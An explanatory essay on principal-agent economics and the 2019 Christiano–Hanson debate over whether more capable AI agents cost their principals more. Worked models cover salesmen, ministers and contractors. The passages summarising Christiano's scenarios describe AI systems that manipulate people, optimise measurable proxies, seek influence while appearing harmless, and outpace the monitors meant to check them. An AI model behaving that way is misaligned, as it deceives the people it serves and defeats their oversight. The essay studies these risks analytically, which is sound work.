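# Do smarter agents cost their principals more? Evidence from history and agency economics

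## What does it mean for agency losses to grow with intelligence?

In economics, an agent is a person, firm or machine that acts on behalf of another person or body, called the principal. Managers are agents of shareholders, lawyers of clients, legislators of voters, and ministers of monarchs. People often hire an agent because the agent can do something better than they can, but that same advantage makes the agent hard to check. Economists call the resulting trouble the principal-agent problem. Whether the problem gets worse as the agent gets smarter became openly disputed in 2019, in an argument about artificial intelligence. Much of that argument was about what "worse" means.

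Suppose a homeowner sells her house through an estate agent who takes 2% of the price. The agent brings an offer of 300,000 in the first week. Another month of viewings would bring 310,000, but would cost the agent 500 in time and travel and add only 200 to the commission, so the agent tells her to accept. She cannot dispute this advice because she does not see how hard the agent looked for buyers (which economists call hidden action or moral hazard) and does not know what buyers would pay for a house like hers (hidden information).

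Her agency loss is what she would have received from a perfectly loyal agent of the same capability, paid only its costs, minus what she actually receives. Suppose the full job costs the agent 4,000. A loyal agent would have sold for 310,000, charged 4,000 and left her with 306,000. The actual agent sold for 300,000, charged 6,000 and left her with 294,000, so her loss is 12,000. Part of this loss is agency rent, the pay or benefit that the agent keeps above the minimum needed to hire it. The quick sale cost the agent 3,500 and earned it 6,000, so the rent is 2,500. The agent gained nothing from the other 9,500, which is the 10,000 that the buyer saved minus the 500 cost of the work that the agent skipped.

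The owner may still have gained from hiring the agent. Her net position is what she ends up with after all agency losses, compared with what she would have had with another agent or none. If she would have got 285,000 on her own, she is 9,000 better off, even though the agent cost her 12,000.

The words "of the same capability" matter, and other definitions leave them out. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), a paper on AI agents, describes agency loss as a gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does. Read literally, that would also count the honest mistakes of a loyal but clumsy agent, and a smarter agent would look better simply by making fewer of them. If we instead compare each agent with a loyal one of equal capability, we expect more from a more capable agent. A brilliant agent can then deliver more than a dull one and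 still show the larger loss, because a loyal agent of equal brilliance would have delivered much more.

The standard breakdown of what agency costs consist of comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and hands over some authority to make decisions. If both parties look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes decide differently from how the principal would wish, and neither of them can prevent this for free. The costs then fall under three heads:

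- Monitoring is what the principal spends on keeping the agent in line. Jensen and Meckling include budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as watching, so a bonus that keeps an agent honest counts too.
- Bonding is what the agent spends on guaranteeing that it will not do certain harmful things, or that it will compensate the principal if it does.
- Residual loss is the money value of whatever divergence remains after both have spent as much on monitoring and bonding as is worth their while.

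Jensen and Meckling analyzed only the owners and top managers of companies, but they insisted that the problem is general and also occurs in places such as universities, unions, government bureaus and the real estate market. The three costs trade off against one another. A company that audits its treasurer every week may lose nothing to theft but still spend heavily on the audits. If more capable agents are harder to watch, some of the cost may be in auditors' fees, which a count of thefts would miss.

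### Four different claims

The claim that smarter agents cost their principals more can mean at least four things. The agency loss may grow in absolute terms. It may grow as a share of what a loyal agent of the same capability would have delivered. The principal may end up worse off than she would have been with a less intelligent agent or with none. Or the tail risk may grow, with very large losses becoming more likely or even larger, whatever happens on average.

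Three imaginary agents, in rising order of capability, show how far apart these are. A principal who hires nobody gets zero.

| Agent | A loyal equal would deliver | The principal gets | Agency loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| B | 300 | 210 | 90 | 30% |
| C | 1,000 | −50 | 1,050 | 105% |

The principal is better off with agent B than with agent A because she takes home 210 instead of 80, even though her loss rises from 20 to 90 and the share lost rises from a fifth to almost a third. An auditor who recorded only losses would miss this gain and report that B is four and a half times as costly as A. Only agent C leaves her poorer for having hired a smarter agent.

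If a loyal agent would deliver V and the share lost is s, the principal gets V × (1 − s). For B, V is 300, so the principal gets less than the 80 that A gave her only if B loses more than 220, or about 73%. When capability triples the value at stake, then, the share lost can rise from 20% to 70% and the principal still comes out ahead. She ends up worse off than with no agent at all only if the share passes 100%. This differs from shirking or overcharging because the agent must destroy or take something that was never part of the expected gain. With agent C, the principal loses the whole 1,000 that a loyal agent would have brought in, plus 50 she already had.

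The table leaves out tail risk because each agent in it has a single certain result. Two agents could both average 210 for their principals, even if one delivered about that much every year and the other delivered somewhat more in nearly every year but, on rare occasions, ruined its principal.

Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence of another. If abler treasurers embezzle larger sums, this supports only the claim that the amount lost grows. A finding that principals do better on average with abler agents counts against the claim that their net position falls, but it doesn't show whether the share lost or the tail risk grows.

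### The 2019 exchange

The dispute began on 17 March 2019 with a forecast by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. *What failure looks like* described two ways AI could go badly wrong without any single machine suddenly seizing power.

The slower of the two starts with trial and error, which works well for goals that someone can measure soon afterwards, such as finding the message that gets Bob to vote for Alice. It is much less useful for working out whether electing Alice would help bring about the society Bob wants. Christiano expected machine learning, which builds software by trial and error on a huge scale, to widen this gap between what is easy to measure and what people want. Police forces would try to reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and investors would have advisers who manipulate them into believing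 that their money had made a difference. For a time people would notice such problems and fix the measures. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would gradually lose control with no obvious moment of failure. He acknowledged that people really would get richer for a while, and that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying or ordinary principal-agent problems.

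Christiano's faster route concerns systems that seek influence for themselves. Training tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because scoring well is a good way to get influence. Such systems would make themselves useful and look harmless until some shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation. At that point the systems would gain nothing more by cooperating. He said he did not know how often training would produce such systems.

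Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied that spring in a blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019). He interpreted the scenario as one about agency, in which AI agents extract more rent and fail their principals more badly as they get more capable, until people are catastrophically worse off than before. In the terms of the table, he took Christiano to be predicting agent C.

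Hanson thought a much milder pattern was more plausible. When people do twice as much and get about twice the value from it, they also lose about twice as much through agency failures, and agents collect about twice the rent. If that rule held in the table, an agent who could deliver 300 would lose 60, compared with A's 20. The loss would still be 20% of the total, and the principal's takings would rise from 80 to 240. He called this pattern "easy to believe" but did not claim to have proved it.

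Hanson then listed many factors that economists have found make agency relations harder, including hidden information and hidden actions, noisy measures of results, impatience, risk aversion, irreplaceable agents, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. His list does not include greater intelligence, other things equal. He added that the usual models already assume perfectly rational agents, in effect infinitely smart ones, and typically yield limited rents and modest failures.

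He imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing a more capable agent, or when the whole pool of candidates becomes more capable. It was even less obvious to him that the child does worst when the agents are as clever as they can be, and he suspected the opposite. He granted that the relation between people and AI might be special in some way, but argued that those who call it radically different from the cases in a large literature should carry the burden of argument. He also thought that even a severe agency problem would not justify trying to solve it so long before anyone knew the details.

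Carlier and Davidson (2020) later wrote in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that Hanson believed the literature to be strong evidence against very high rents. Hanson objected that he had never said so. He had said only which side bore the burden of proof, a weaker claim that is harder to refute with a few counterexamples.

In a reply beneath Hanson's post, Christiano argued that economists would usually treat a more intelligent agent as one with more information, and that many problems they describe as missing information involve things the principal could in theory have worked out. Anyone who accepts that hidden information causes agency losses, he said, should therefore expect intelligence to cause them too. He added that the models that make the agent infinitely smart also make the principal infinitely smart. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information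 cause agency problems, such as what an agent knows about its own ability and effort, and that he saw no obvious reason why smarter agents should have much more of it. He said that if relative intelligence creates large agency problems, somebody should be able to write down a model that shows it.

Christiano also argued that Hanson had misread the fear. The scenario concerned people's influence over the future more than any absolute loss, and Christiano did not think it very different from the familiar worry that AI systems will earn, save and end up owning most of the capital. Carlier and Davidson asked him about this while preparing their own analysis, and they quote his answer that people are better off in absolute terms unless a conflict follows, much as a rising China makes Americans richer. But he added that people have also introduced a competitor, enriched by agency rents, and that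 they care about their share of influence as well as their wealth.

The table roughly illustrates what he meant. Suppose that agents A and B keep everything the principal loses. She holds 80% of the total with A and 70% with B, though she is much richer with B. Switching from A to B looks fine if only the amount she receives matters. But someone who thinks that control of the future goes to whoever holds most of the resources will see her smaller share as the start of a problem, even though she is better off overall.

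Carlier and Davidson also distinguished agency rents, which are an agent's gains from the task the principal gave it, from whatever the agent later does with those gains. If an agent spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots the principal, the principal is badly harmed, but no economist would count the harm as an agency rent. On their reading, the large losses in Christiano's scenario are of this later kind, so research on the size of rents cannot show how likely they are. They also admitted that they could not tell from the original post whether people would be better off in absolute terms, which suggests that Hanson's reading was a natural one. Hanson was still puzzled in September 2019. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he recalled being "kind of baffled" by the reply because he had thought that an agency problem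 was the whole point of the post.

Christiano also replied to the example of the twelve-year-old monarch. He argued that the child is worse off when the king next door gets much smarter advisers, because the child must then rely more on his own advisers to keep up, and must give away influence he would rather have kept. This harm comes from rivalry between principals and doesn't require any minister to betray anyone. Hanson asked for a model of this too, in which two competitors both lose when the agents available to them become more capable.

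Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, took the example more literally. In a reply published on 22 May 2019, he named real child rulers whose guardians or chief ministers had pushed them aside, including Edward V of England, and added that the same had happened to plenty of adult emperors, kings and tsars. His larger objection was that Hanson relied on economic research, which mostly covers places where institutions are strong and someone punishes an agent who goes too far. In politics, and wherever else agents could get away with it, Armstrong argued, they had betrayed their principals to the utmost. Hanson's argument therefore also needs to assume that institutions or rivals will be able to restrain powerful AI agents. Armstrong did not think anyone could count on that, though he left the question for separate study. Carlier and Davidson restate the objection in terms of contracts,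 noting that most of the models assume the parties can rely on enforcement.

Hanson answered in the comments on his own post that economists, lawyers, sociologists and political scientists all use the literature on agency, and that parts of it do not rely on enforceable contracts. History contains many agency failures, some of them by smart agents, but a handful of such cases is hardly evidence that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter. Showing that would require the base rate, meaning how often agents betray their principals among all comparable cases, including forgotten ones such as a clever minister who served a king loyally for thirty years and retired.

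### Level and gap

The participants did not always use "smarter" in the same sense, and it can refer to either an agent's capability or the capability gap. Capability is how well an agent can reach its aims through knowledge, planning and skill. The capability gap is the difference between the agent's capability and the principal's. An estate agent who sells one house for a retired surveyor and the next for a first-time seller is equally capable in both sales, but the gap is much wider in the second. If everybody in the market, including sellers, took a course in property valuation, the agents' capability would rise but the gap might not change.

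In Hanson's monarch example, the agent's intelligence and its gap over the principal grow together, because the child stays the same while the minister gets cleverer. Christiano said that the models Hanson cited make both sides perfectly rational. If so, the agent's intelligence is as high as it can be and the gap in reasoning power is zero, although the agent may still know facts that the principal does not. The deposed children on Armstrong's list are cases with a wide gap but not necessarily a highly intelligent agent, since even a guardian of ordinary ability is far more capable than a ten-year-old. To separate the two effects in the historical record, one could compare child rulers with adult rulers who had ministers of similar quality, which changes the gap and holds the agent's intelligence roughly steady. Comparing able ministers with mediocre ones under the same king would change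 both.

Christiano's faster scenario depends on the gap. He wrote that anyone trying to suppress influence-seeking systems needs some kind of "epistemic advantage" over them, meaning that the suppressor must know or understand something they do not. Once people fall behind, the monitors must be automated systems too, and he expected the same pressures to act on those. The width of the gap therefore depends on who is counted on the principal's side. A company that cannot follow its treasurer's bookkeeping can hire an auditor who can, and the gap is then between the treasurer and the auditor, as long as the auditor stays loyal.

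## What do standard economic models predict for a smarter agent?

Economists rarely include intelligence directly in their models of agency. They describe an agent by its cost of effort, its chance of success, its private knowledge and its own aim, so they can represent a smarter agent only by changing one or more of these. Whether the principal gains or loses depends heavily on which ones change.

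In their textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) say that an agency problem arises only when the agent wants something different from what the principal wants and also knows or does something the principal cannot see. If the principal could see everything, she could write a contract that made even a selfish agent do exactly what she would have done herself, and if they wanted the same thing, she could simply ask. They quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed in 1968 that a principal picks an agent for its specialized knowledge and so can never hope to check its work completely. On that view, hiring any expert means leaving some of its work unchecked, but it doesn't follow that more expertise makes the agency problem worse.

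### Paying for effort that the principal cannot see

Suppose a shop owner hires a salesman to win one contract, which is worth V to her. He wins it with probability pH if he works hard and with a lower probability, pL, if he doesn't. For him, the time and trouble of working hard are as bad as losing c in money. She sees only whether he wins the contract. She can pay him a bonus if he does, but she can't fine him if he doesn't, because he has no savings. Both care only about average amounts, and he has no other job to go to.

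Call the bonus w. Working earns him pH × w − c on average, and coasting earns him pL × w. He works only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means that w must be at least c/(pH − pL). She has no reason to pay more than that. His average pay is then pH·c/(pH − pL), and subtracting the c that the work costs him leaves a rent of

pL·c/(pH − pL).

He collects this rent because he could coast and still win the bonus with probability pL, so the owner has to make working at least as attractive. If coasting never won a contract, pL and the rent would both be zero. The rent would also disappear if he had savings, because the owner could charge him that amount in advance for the job.

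Let V be 200 and c be 10, with pL at 0.4 and pH at 0.8. The bonus is 25, and she pays it 80% of the time, so he earns 20 on average and keeps a rent of 10 after his costs. She gets 160 on average before paying the bonus and 140 after. A loyal salesman of the same ability who charged only his costs would leave her with 150, so her agency loss is 10, all of it rent.

A cleverer salesman might differ from this one in several ways:

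| Salesman | pL | pH | c | Bonus | Rent | Owner nets | A loyal equal would deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.8 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Better when he works | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Better either way | 0.6 | 0.9 | 10 | 33.3 | 20 | 150 | 170 |
| Better mostly when he coasts | 0.6 | 0.85 | 10 | 40 | 24 | 136 | 160 |
| Faster | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 150 | 155 |

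If skill helps only when the agent works, a more skilled agent wins more often, and a win becomes better evidence that he worked, so the owner can motivate him with a smaller bonus. Her net payoff rises from 140 to 162, while his rent falls from 10 to 8. Speed also helps her because it lowers the cost of his effort, and his rent is proportional to that cost.

Skill that brings success without effort works differently. A salesman with enough charm and contacts may win 60% of his contracts by turning up. The owner then learns less about his effort from a win, so she must offer more to make effort worthwhile for him. If he wins 90% of contracts when he makes the effort (pH = 0.9), his rent doubles to 20 and the share she loses rises from about 7% to about 12%. She still nets 150, 10 more than before.

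If the extra skill helps mostly when he coasts, and pH rises only to 0.85, she nets 136. That is 4 less than with the original salesman, even though the new one is better whether or not he tries. So a smarter agent can hurt a principal even in a textbook model where everyone reasons perfectly, though the loss here is small. She can always pay him nothing and let him coast, which brings in 120 on average, and that minimum rises with his skill. She could also avoid the loss by hiring the original salesman, if he is still available and she can tell the two apart. This separates two cases that Robin Hanson put side by side in his example of the child monarch. A principal who chooses well from a wider pool cannot lose on average, but she can lose if every candidate changes in the wrong way at once.

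The same formula can be used to check Hanson's proportional rule that people who do twice as much lose twice as much. The rent does not depend on V, so a contract worth 400 that takes the same effort still costs the owner only 10 in rent. If the effort also doubles, the rent doubles to 20 and she nets 280. His rule therefore holds exactly when a bigger job is a scaled-up copy of a smaller one. If skill changes how strongly a good result indicates effort, the loss can grow more or less than proportionally.

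### An agent who knows more than the principal

Now suppose a queen must decide how much to spend on a harbor. The right amount could be anything from 0 to 1 million crowns, with every amount equally likely. Her loss is the square of the error, so being wrong by 0.2 million is four times as bad as being wrong by 0.1 million. Her minister likes harbors and has a bias, b, which is how much he would overspend if he knew the right amount and the choice were his. He learns the right amount with probability θ and otherwise knows no more than she does.

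If the queen decides alone, she does best to spend 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she hands the decision to the minister, he spends b too much when he knows the right figure, which costs her b². When he doesn't know it, he spends 0.5 + b, which costs her b² plus the same 1/12 she would have suffered from her own ignorance. Her average loss is

b² + (1 − θ)/12.

With a bias of b = 0.1, the principal loses about 0.052 if her minister knows the answer half the time and 0.010 if he always knows it. Both losses are smaller than if she decided alone. With a loyal minister who knows the answer with probability θ, she would still lose (1 − θ)/12. The biased minister adds b² to that loss, however much he knows. This agency loss falls from 24% to 12% of the benefit a loyal minister would have brought as the minister goes from half-informed to fully informed.

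A more knowledgeable minister therefore helps the queen unless his bias grows too. The fully informed minister does her more harm than the half-informed one only if his bias exceeds about 0.23, more than twice what it was. Nothing in the model connects θ to b, so anyone who expects smarter agents to be worse has to explain separately why their aims would lie further from the principal's.

The queen might prefer to keep the decision and ask the minister for advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a biased, better-informed sender who advises a receiver, who then acts. The minister cannot credibly name an exact figure. If the queen believed him, he would add 0.1 to the truth, and once she learned to subtract 0.1, he would add more. Crawford and Sobel found that in equilibrium he in effect reports only which of several ranges the right amount falls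 in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

With a bias of 0.1, the minister can credibly report only two ranges, "small" for anything below 0.3 and "large" for anything above. If he says "small", the queen spends 0.15, the middle of that range, and if he says "large", she spends 0.65. The dividing line is 0.3 because when that is the right amount, the minister would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either response, so he doesn't care which word he uses. Below that point he prefers the queen's response to "small", and above it he prefers her response to "large", so he has no reason to lie about the range. With a bias of 0.02, he could credibly report five ranges. With a bias of 0.25 or more, he can tell her nothing useful, and she ignores him.

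With the two-word advice, the queen's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she decides alone and 0.010 if she lets the minister decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal does better to hand over control than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A limit set in advance can still help. If the queen lets the minister decide but forbids him to spend more than 0.9, her loss falls slightly, from 0.010 to about 0.009.

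The harbor model supports part of Paul Christiano's claim that intelligence causes agency losses in the same way as hidden information. The queen's choices and losses are the same whether the minister knows the right figure because he has a survey she has not seen or because he can do the engineering from a survey they have both read. His knowledge also creates an agency loss under advice. If he knew nothing, the agency loss would be zero, because a loyal minister who also knew nothing would do no better for her. When he knows everything, the agency loss is 0.031. But her total loss falls from 0.083 to 0.031 over the same change, so she is much better off with the informed minister.

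Hanson replied that only some kinds of information cause trouble, and gave an agent's ability and effort as examples. That list is too short, because in Crawford and Sobel's model the sender's private knowledge about the world is enough to cause a loss when his aims differ from the receiver's. The salesman who wins contracts while coasting also illustrates one reason why an agent's ability might make his effort harder to judge, since he gets good results whether or not he tries. Hanson was right that information alone does no damage, since a minister who shared the queen's aims could know everything without causing her any loss.

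Christiano's comparison also has a limit that counts against Hanson's view. The queen in the model lacks one number but understands everything else, including how much the minister likes harbors and what he must mean when he calls for a "large" one. A person who cannot follow the engineering may also be unable to work out how an expert would shade his advice. The model treats the first problem as missing information but cannot represent the second.

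### Officials too clumsy to obey

Besides knowledge, capability can mean an official's ability to do roughly what he sets out to do. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, analyzed governments whose officials lack this ability. They found that such officials are harder to control, even though they may be less able to outwit anyone, because their lack of ability weakens their incentive to obey.

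The companion chapter *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance* explains the mechanism. A law sets upper and lower limits on policy, and the official would prefer a policy outside them. He aims for a particular policy but misses by a random amount, with small misses more likely than large ones. The politicians can see the resulting policy but not the one he aimed for. If the result is outside the limits, they catch him with some probability and he incurs a penalty.

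Suppose the law caps imports of a product at 100 tonnes and the official wants to let in 150. If his customs posts are accurate to within a tonne, he can aim for 99 and never break the law, while aiming for 103 guarantees a breach. The threat of a penalty therefore strongly influences his choice. If the posts can be wrong by 40 tonnes in either direction, he would have to aim for 60 to be sure of complying, which is far below what he wants. Moving his aim from 100 to 103 would barely change his chance of a breach. He gains little by trying to comply, so he aims closer to 150.

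Huber and McCarty call this the compliance effect, to distinguish it from the waste that errors cause. When the expected penalty is small compared with the size of the errors, the farthest a law can move an official from his preferred policy is inversely proportional to his largest possible error, so halving that error doubles the distance. Politicians who rely on clumsy officials must therefore write looser laws and get less of what they want. Huber and McCarty conclude that politicians should always prefer capable officials, even ones who sympathize with the other party.

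They also point to a pattern in American history that fits the argument. In the decade before the 1883 civil service reform law, Congress made about 240 changes to the federal code per two-year term. It made about 340 per term in the decade after, and later more than 1,300, as merit rules spread to 80% of the federal workforce by 1920. They warn that this is not hard evidence that better officials caused more legislation. A count of laws also does not measure whether officials obeyed them.

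This is the standard models' clearest result in favor of smarter agents, but it depends on what kind of ability improves. Huber and McCarty assume that politicians know as much as officials about which policies will work, though they note that most theories of delegation assume officials know more. They also hold the chance of getting caught fixed, but an official who can run an accurate customs post may be equally good at doctoring its records.

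Suppose, in their formula, that the legislature and the president each have a 25% chance of stepping in to set the policy themselves, and that the legislature also has a 25% chance of catching a breach. With a penalty of 0.8 and a largest error of 1, the law can pull the official 0.2 away from his preferred policy. If an abler official makes errors half as large, the pull rises to 0.4. If he also halves the legislature's chances of stepping in and of catching him, the pull drops to 0.16, less than the 0.2 for the less able official. A cleverer official could easily be better both at carrying out orders, which makes him easier to control, and at evading inspection, which makes him harder to control.

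### Why a rational principal never expects to lose by delegating

The principal is never worse off in these examples than she would have been without an agent. This follows from how economists build the models. The principal correctly predicts what she can expect from delegating and delegates only if that is more than she would get on her own, so she never expects to do worse by delegating. A reader who replied to Hanson in 2019 objected that if the standard model guarantees that a rational principal does at least as well as she would by handing over no control, it cannot represent an AI system that makes people worse off than having none. The lack of such disasters in the literature would then result from its assumptions and would not be evidence about agents.

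The objection is sound, but it applies only to the claim that delegating leaves people worse off than not delegating. In the standard models, agency losses can still grow with skill. The example of the salesman whose greater skill helped mostly when he was coasting shows that a principal can also do worse with a more able agent than with a less able one.

The guarantee takes one line to prove, but it depends on its assumptions. The first is that the principal's forecast is right. Suppose the queen believes that her fully informed minister has a bias of 0.1 when it is really 0.4. She expects to lose 0.010 by letting him decide but loses 0.160, nearly twice what she would have lost by deciding alone. She must also know every action open to him. If she never considers that he could use the harbor budget to hire soldiers, she cannot include that in her forecast, however well she reasons about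 the rest.

The guarantee also covers only what the owner expects to gain on average, so she can still be ruined. Suppose that the original salesman, who nets the shop owner 140, also has a 1% chance of signing something that costs her 5,000. That takes 50 off the average, so she still expects to gain 90 and it makes sense to hire him. If a hundred owners do the same, about one of them will be ruined. At a 3% chance she would expect to lose 10 and would turn him away. An owner who believes the chance is 1% when it is really 3% will hire him and lose money on average. People find it hard to tell 1% from 3% when judging rare events, so the assumption of accurate forecasts is hardest to meet for rare, large losses.

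The principal must also be free to refuse, and she can lose that freedom if the agent becomes impossible to dismiss. For example, a minister who commands the army for ten years can take away the choice the queen had when she appointed him. If she foresaw this, she counted it against him when deciding whether to appoint him, and the guarantee still holds. Otherwise, the guarantee never applied to her situation.

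A principal can also lose when her rivals get smarter agents. Suppose the queen once got 100 on her own and 140 with a minister. Then the king next door finds brilliant advisers, and her payoffs drop to 20 on her own and 60 with a minister. Delegating still makes her 40 better off than refusing, but she is 80 worse off than she was before advisers improved. Christiano described this harm when he answered the example of the child monarch. Comparing delegating with refusing doesn't reveal it, because the rival's advisers have lowered both payoffs. These figures only illustrate the harm. They assume the loss, so they are not the model of it that Hanson asked for.

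The guarantee can hold even when courts are weak. Laffont and Martimort assume a benevolent court that enforces the contract and punishes whoever breaks it, the kind of institution Stuart Armstrong accused Hanson of taking for granted. If the principal knows the courts are weak, she expects to gain less from delegating and does it less often, but she still never expects to end up below u. Weak courts make delegating leave her worse off on average only when she thinks they are stronger than they are.

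### Rational agents with equally rational principals

The examples above fit Hanson's remark that these models already assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest losses. The salesman calculates exactly whether a bonus is worth the effort, and the minister always picks the word that brings spending closest to what he wants. Yet the owner loses 10 of a possible 150, and the queen is better off listening to her minister than ignoring him.

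But Christiano's reply, that the models make the principal infinitely smart too, is also fair. The owner knows the salesman's chances of success with and without effort and how much he dislikes the effort, and from these she calculates the smallest bonus that will keep him working. The queen knows the size of her minister's bias and correctly interprets everything he tells her. In each model the principal lacks a fact or cannot see an action, but she reasons as well as the agent does. Economists can vary how much the agent knows, how hard the work is and how far apart the two sides' aims are, but they do not usually vary how well one side reasons compared with the other.

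Carlier and Davidson searched the literature and consulted specialists in contract theory, and found that models with a principal who reasons less well than the agent are very rare. Laffont and Martimort leave the limits of rational behavior to the last chapter of their book and give the topic about three of more than 360 pages.

Hanson's remark establishes that an agent's great intelligence does not by itself ruin a principal who can match it. This counts against the view that brilliant agents are ungovernable simply because they are brilliant. But the remark cannot show what happens as the agent becomes smarter than the principal, because all of these results come from cases where the agent is no smarter.

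A small mistake by the principal can change the results a lot. Suppose the shop owner wrongly believes that a salesman who coasts never wins a contract. She calculates that a bonus of 12.5 is enough to make the original salesman work. With that bonus, working gains him nothing after his costs, while coasting earns him 5 on average, so he coasts. She nets 75 instead of 140, even though he is no cleverer than before.

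## Are there models in which a smarter agent leaves the principal worse off?

In the comment where he asked Christiano for a concrete model, Hanson also wrote that economists had already modeled perfectly rational agents working for principals of limited rationality, and had not found huge added rents. That finding would answer much of the question, because the standard theory assumes full rationality on both sides and so cannot address this case. But Hanson did not name any of these models.

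A reader on a discussion forum asked which ones he meant. The reader found the conclusion surprising and suspected it depended on assumptions that would not hold between people and advanced AI. Hanson replied that the literature was vast and linked to a search for "principal agent". The reader had already searched the five review articles cited in Hanson's post, and other sources, without finding any model of the kind Hanson described. Hanson then added "bounded rationality" to the search terms and linked to three works.

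In *Bounded Rationality in Principal-Agent Relationships*, Erlei ran six versions of a standard hidden-action experiment in the laboratory. People's behavior contradicted established agency theory in all six, and a model of error-prone choice came much closer to what they did. *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions* (Chen and Zhao, 2013) considers an agent who may overlook something important. The reader answered that all three works either paired an agent of limited rationality with a fully rational principal or limited both sides equally. If so, none of them supports Hanson's claim.

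Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's rationality is more limited than the agent's. One is Zhao's *Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (2008), in which either side can be the limited one. Carlier and Davidson argued that such papers are rare because few economists model limited rationality, and those who do often have in mind a firm that exploits its customers. The firm offers the contract, so it counts as the principal. The smarter party in these models is therefore the principal, whereas Hanson asked about smarter agents.

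A commenter who admired their analysis complained that it did not describe how they had searched for papers. Much of their conclusion depends on their not having found papers, so readers needed that description to repeat the search or notice what it had missed.

Hanson had a different objection. He wrote that real agency relations are no doubt full of things that principals fail to think of. But if models without such blind spots failed to explain a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had plenty of reason to model them. He therefore put a mild burden of proof on anyone who thinks blind spots matter a great deal.

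But economists also avoided the subject because they lacked the mathematics for it. *Unawareness and Contracts* (Zhao, 2010) describes the difficulty. The usual model of knowledge lists every possible state of the world and specifies which ones a person can rule out. In 1998 a group of theorists proved that, under mild conditions, a person in such a model either overlooks nothing or knows nothing. In 2006 two groups independently found a way around this by leaving whole questions, rather than single states, out of a person's picture of the world. These tools were only fourteen years old when Hanson cited the lack of models in his 2020 reply to Carlier and Davidson, so that lack was weaker evidence than he suggested.

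### Actions the principal has never thought of

Economists use the word "unawareness" for a principal's failure to conceive of an action that the agent can take. Zhao describes it as not knowing something and not knowing that one doesn't know it. A homeowner who wonders whether her builder will use cheap wiring is uncertain rather than unaware, and she can hire an inspector or hold back part of the fee. If it has never occurred to her that wiring comes in different qualities, she does neither.

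In Zhao's model of hidden action, the principal writes a contract based on what she thinks the agent can do, and his actions may surprise her after she signs it. Carlier and Davidson describe a model of this type in which an employer does not realize that a worker can improve this month's results by making later ones worse. A worker who has noticed this option is better off, but using it harms the employer. This result is unsurprising because the harm follows almost directly from what the employer has overlooked.

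An agent's awareness of his options can also cost the principal money, even if she overlooks nothing herself. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) studies a principal who knows more than her agent about what he could do. The shop owner from the earlier example would keep 150 if her salesman had never thought of coasting, because she would only have to compensate him for his effort. Once he knows that he could coast, she keeps 140. An employer in this position would rather not write a contract that lists many forbidden ways to idle, because the agent could learn about them by reading it.

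By the same logic, if the salesman coasts out of habit and has never thought of a better way to sell, the owner gains by telling him about one, provided the improvement is worth more than the extra pay. So whether she wants a more aware agent depends on what he would do if she told him nothing.

Models in which the agent sees more than the principal have become less rare since Carlier and Davidson's search. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) reviews several and adds one about a buyer who has not thought of all the costs a supplier might have. Before she makes her offer, the supplier can tell her about possibilities she has missed. A supplier whose costs are higher than any she has imagined will tell her, because otherwise her offer will not cover them. But if she has overlooked only the possibility of lower costs, no supplier will tell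 her, whatever his costs, because the news would make all suppliers look expensive.

A defense ministry might value a radar at 120 and believe that a contractor's cost is equally likely to be 60 or 80. If it offers 80, any contractor accepts and the ministry gains 40. If it offers 60, it gains 60 half the time, or 30 on average, so it offers 80. Now a cleverer contractor finds a way to build the radar for 40, which nobody at the ministry has imagined.

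| Contractor's cost | A loyal contractor would leave the ministry with | The ministry gains | Agency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

The agency loss rises with the contractor's skill, but the ministry's net position stays the same because the contractor keeps all the benefit of that skill. This supports a claim that losses grow with capability, but the ministry has no reason to prefer a less skilled contractor.

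Unawareness can also lead principals to give agents more freedom. In *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021), the agent reveals only some of the circumstances the principal has failed to foresee. Francetich and Schipper report that, in this model, principals who overlook more circumstances let the agent choose from a larger set of projects. If that holds more widely, principals who overlook more are less likely to limit their agents, even though they have more reason to.

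### Managers who choose complicated methods

A principal who foresees everything can still lose when agents choose what kind of expert to become. Biais and Landier made an early version of this argument in *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents* (2013), which Carlier and Davidson cited as a reason to expect higher rents if AI makes tasks more complex. *Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents* (Biais and Landier, 2018) sets out the full model.

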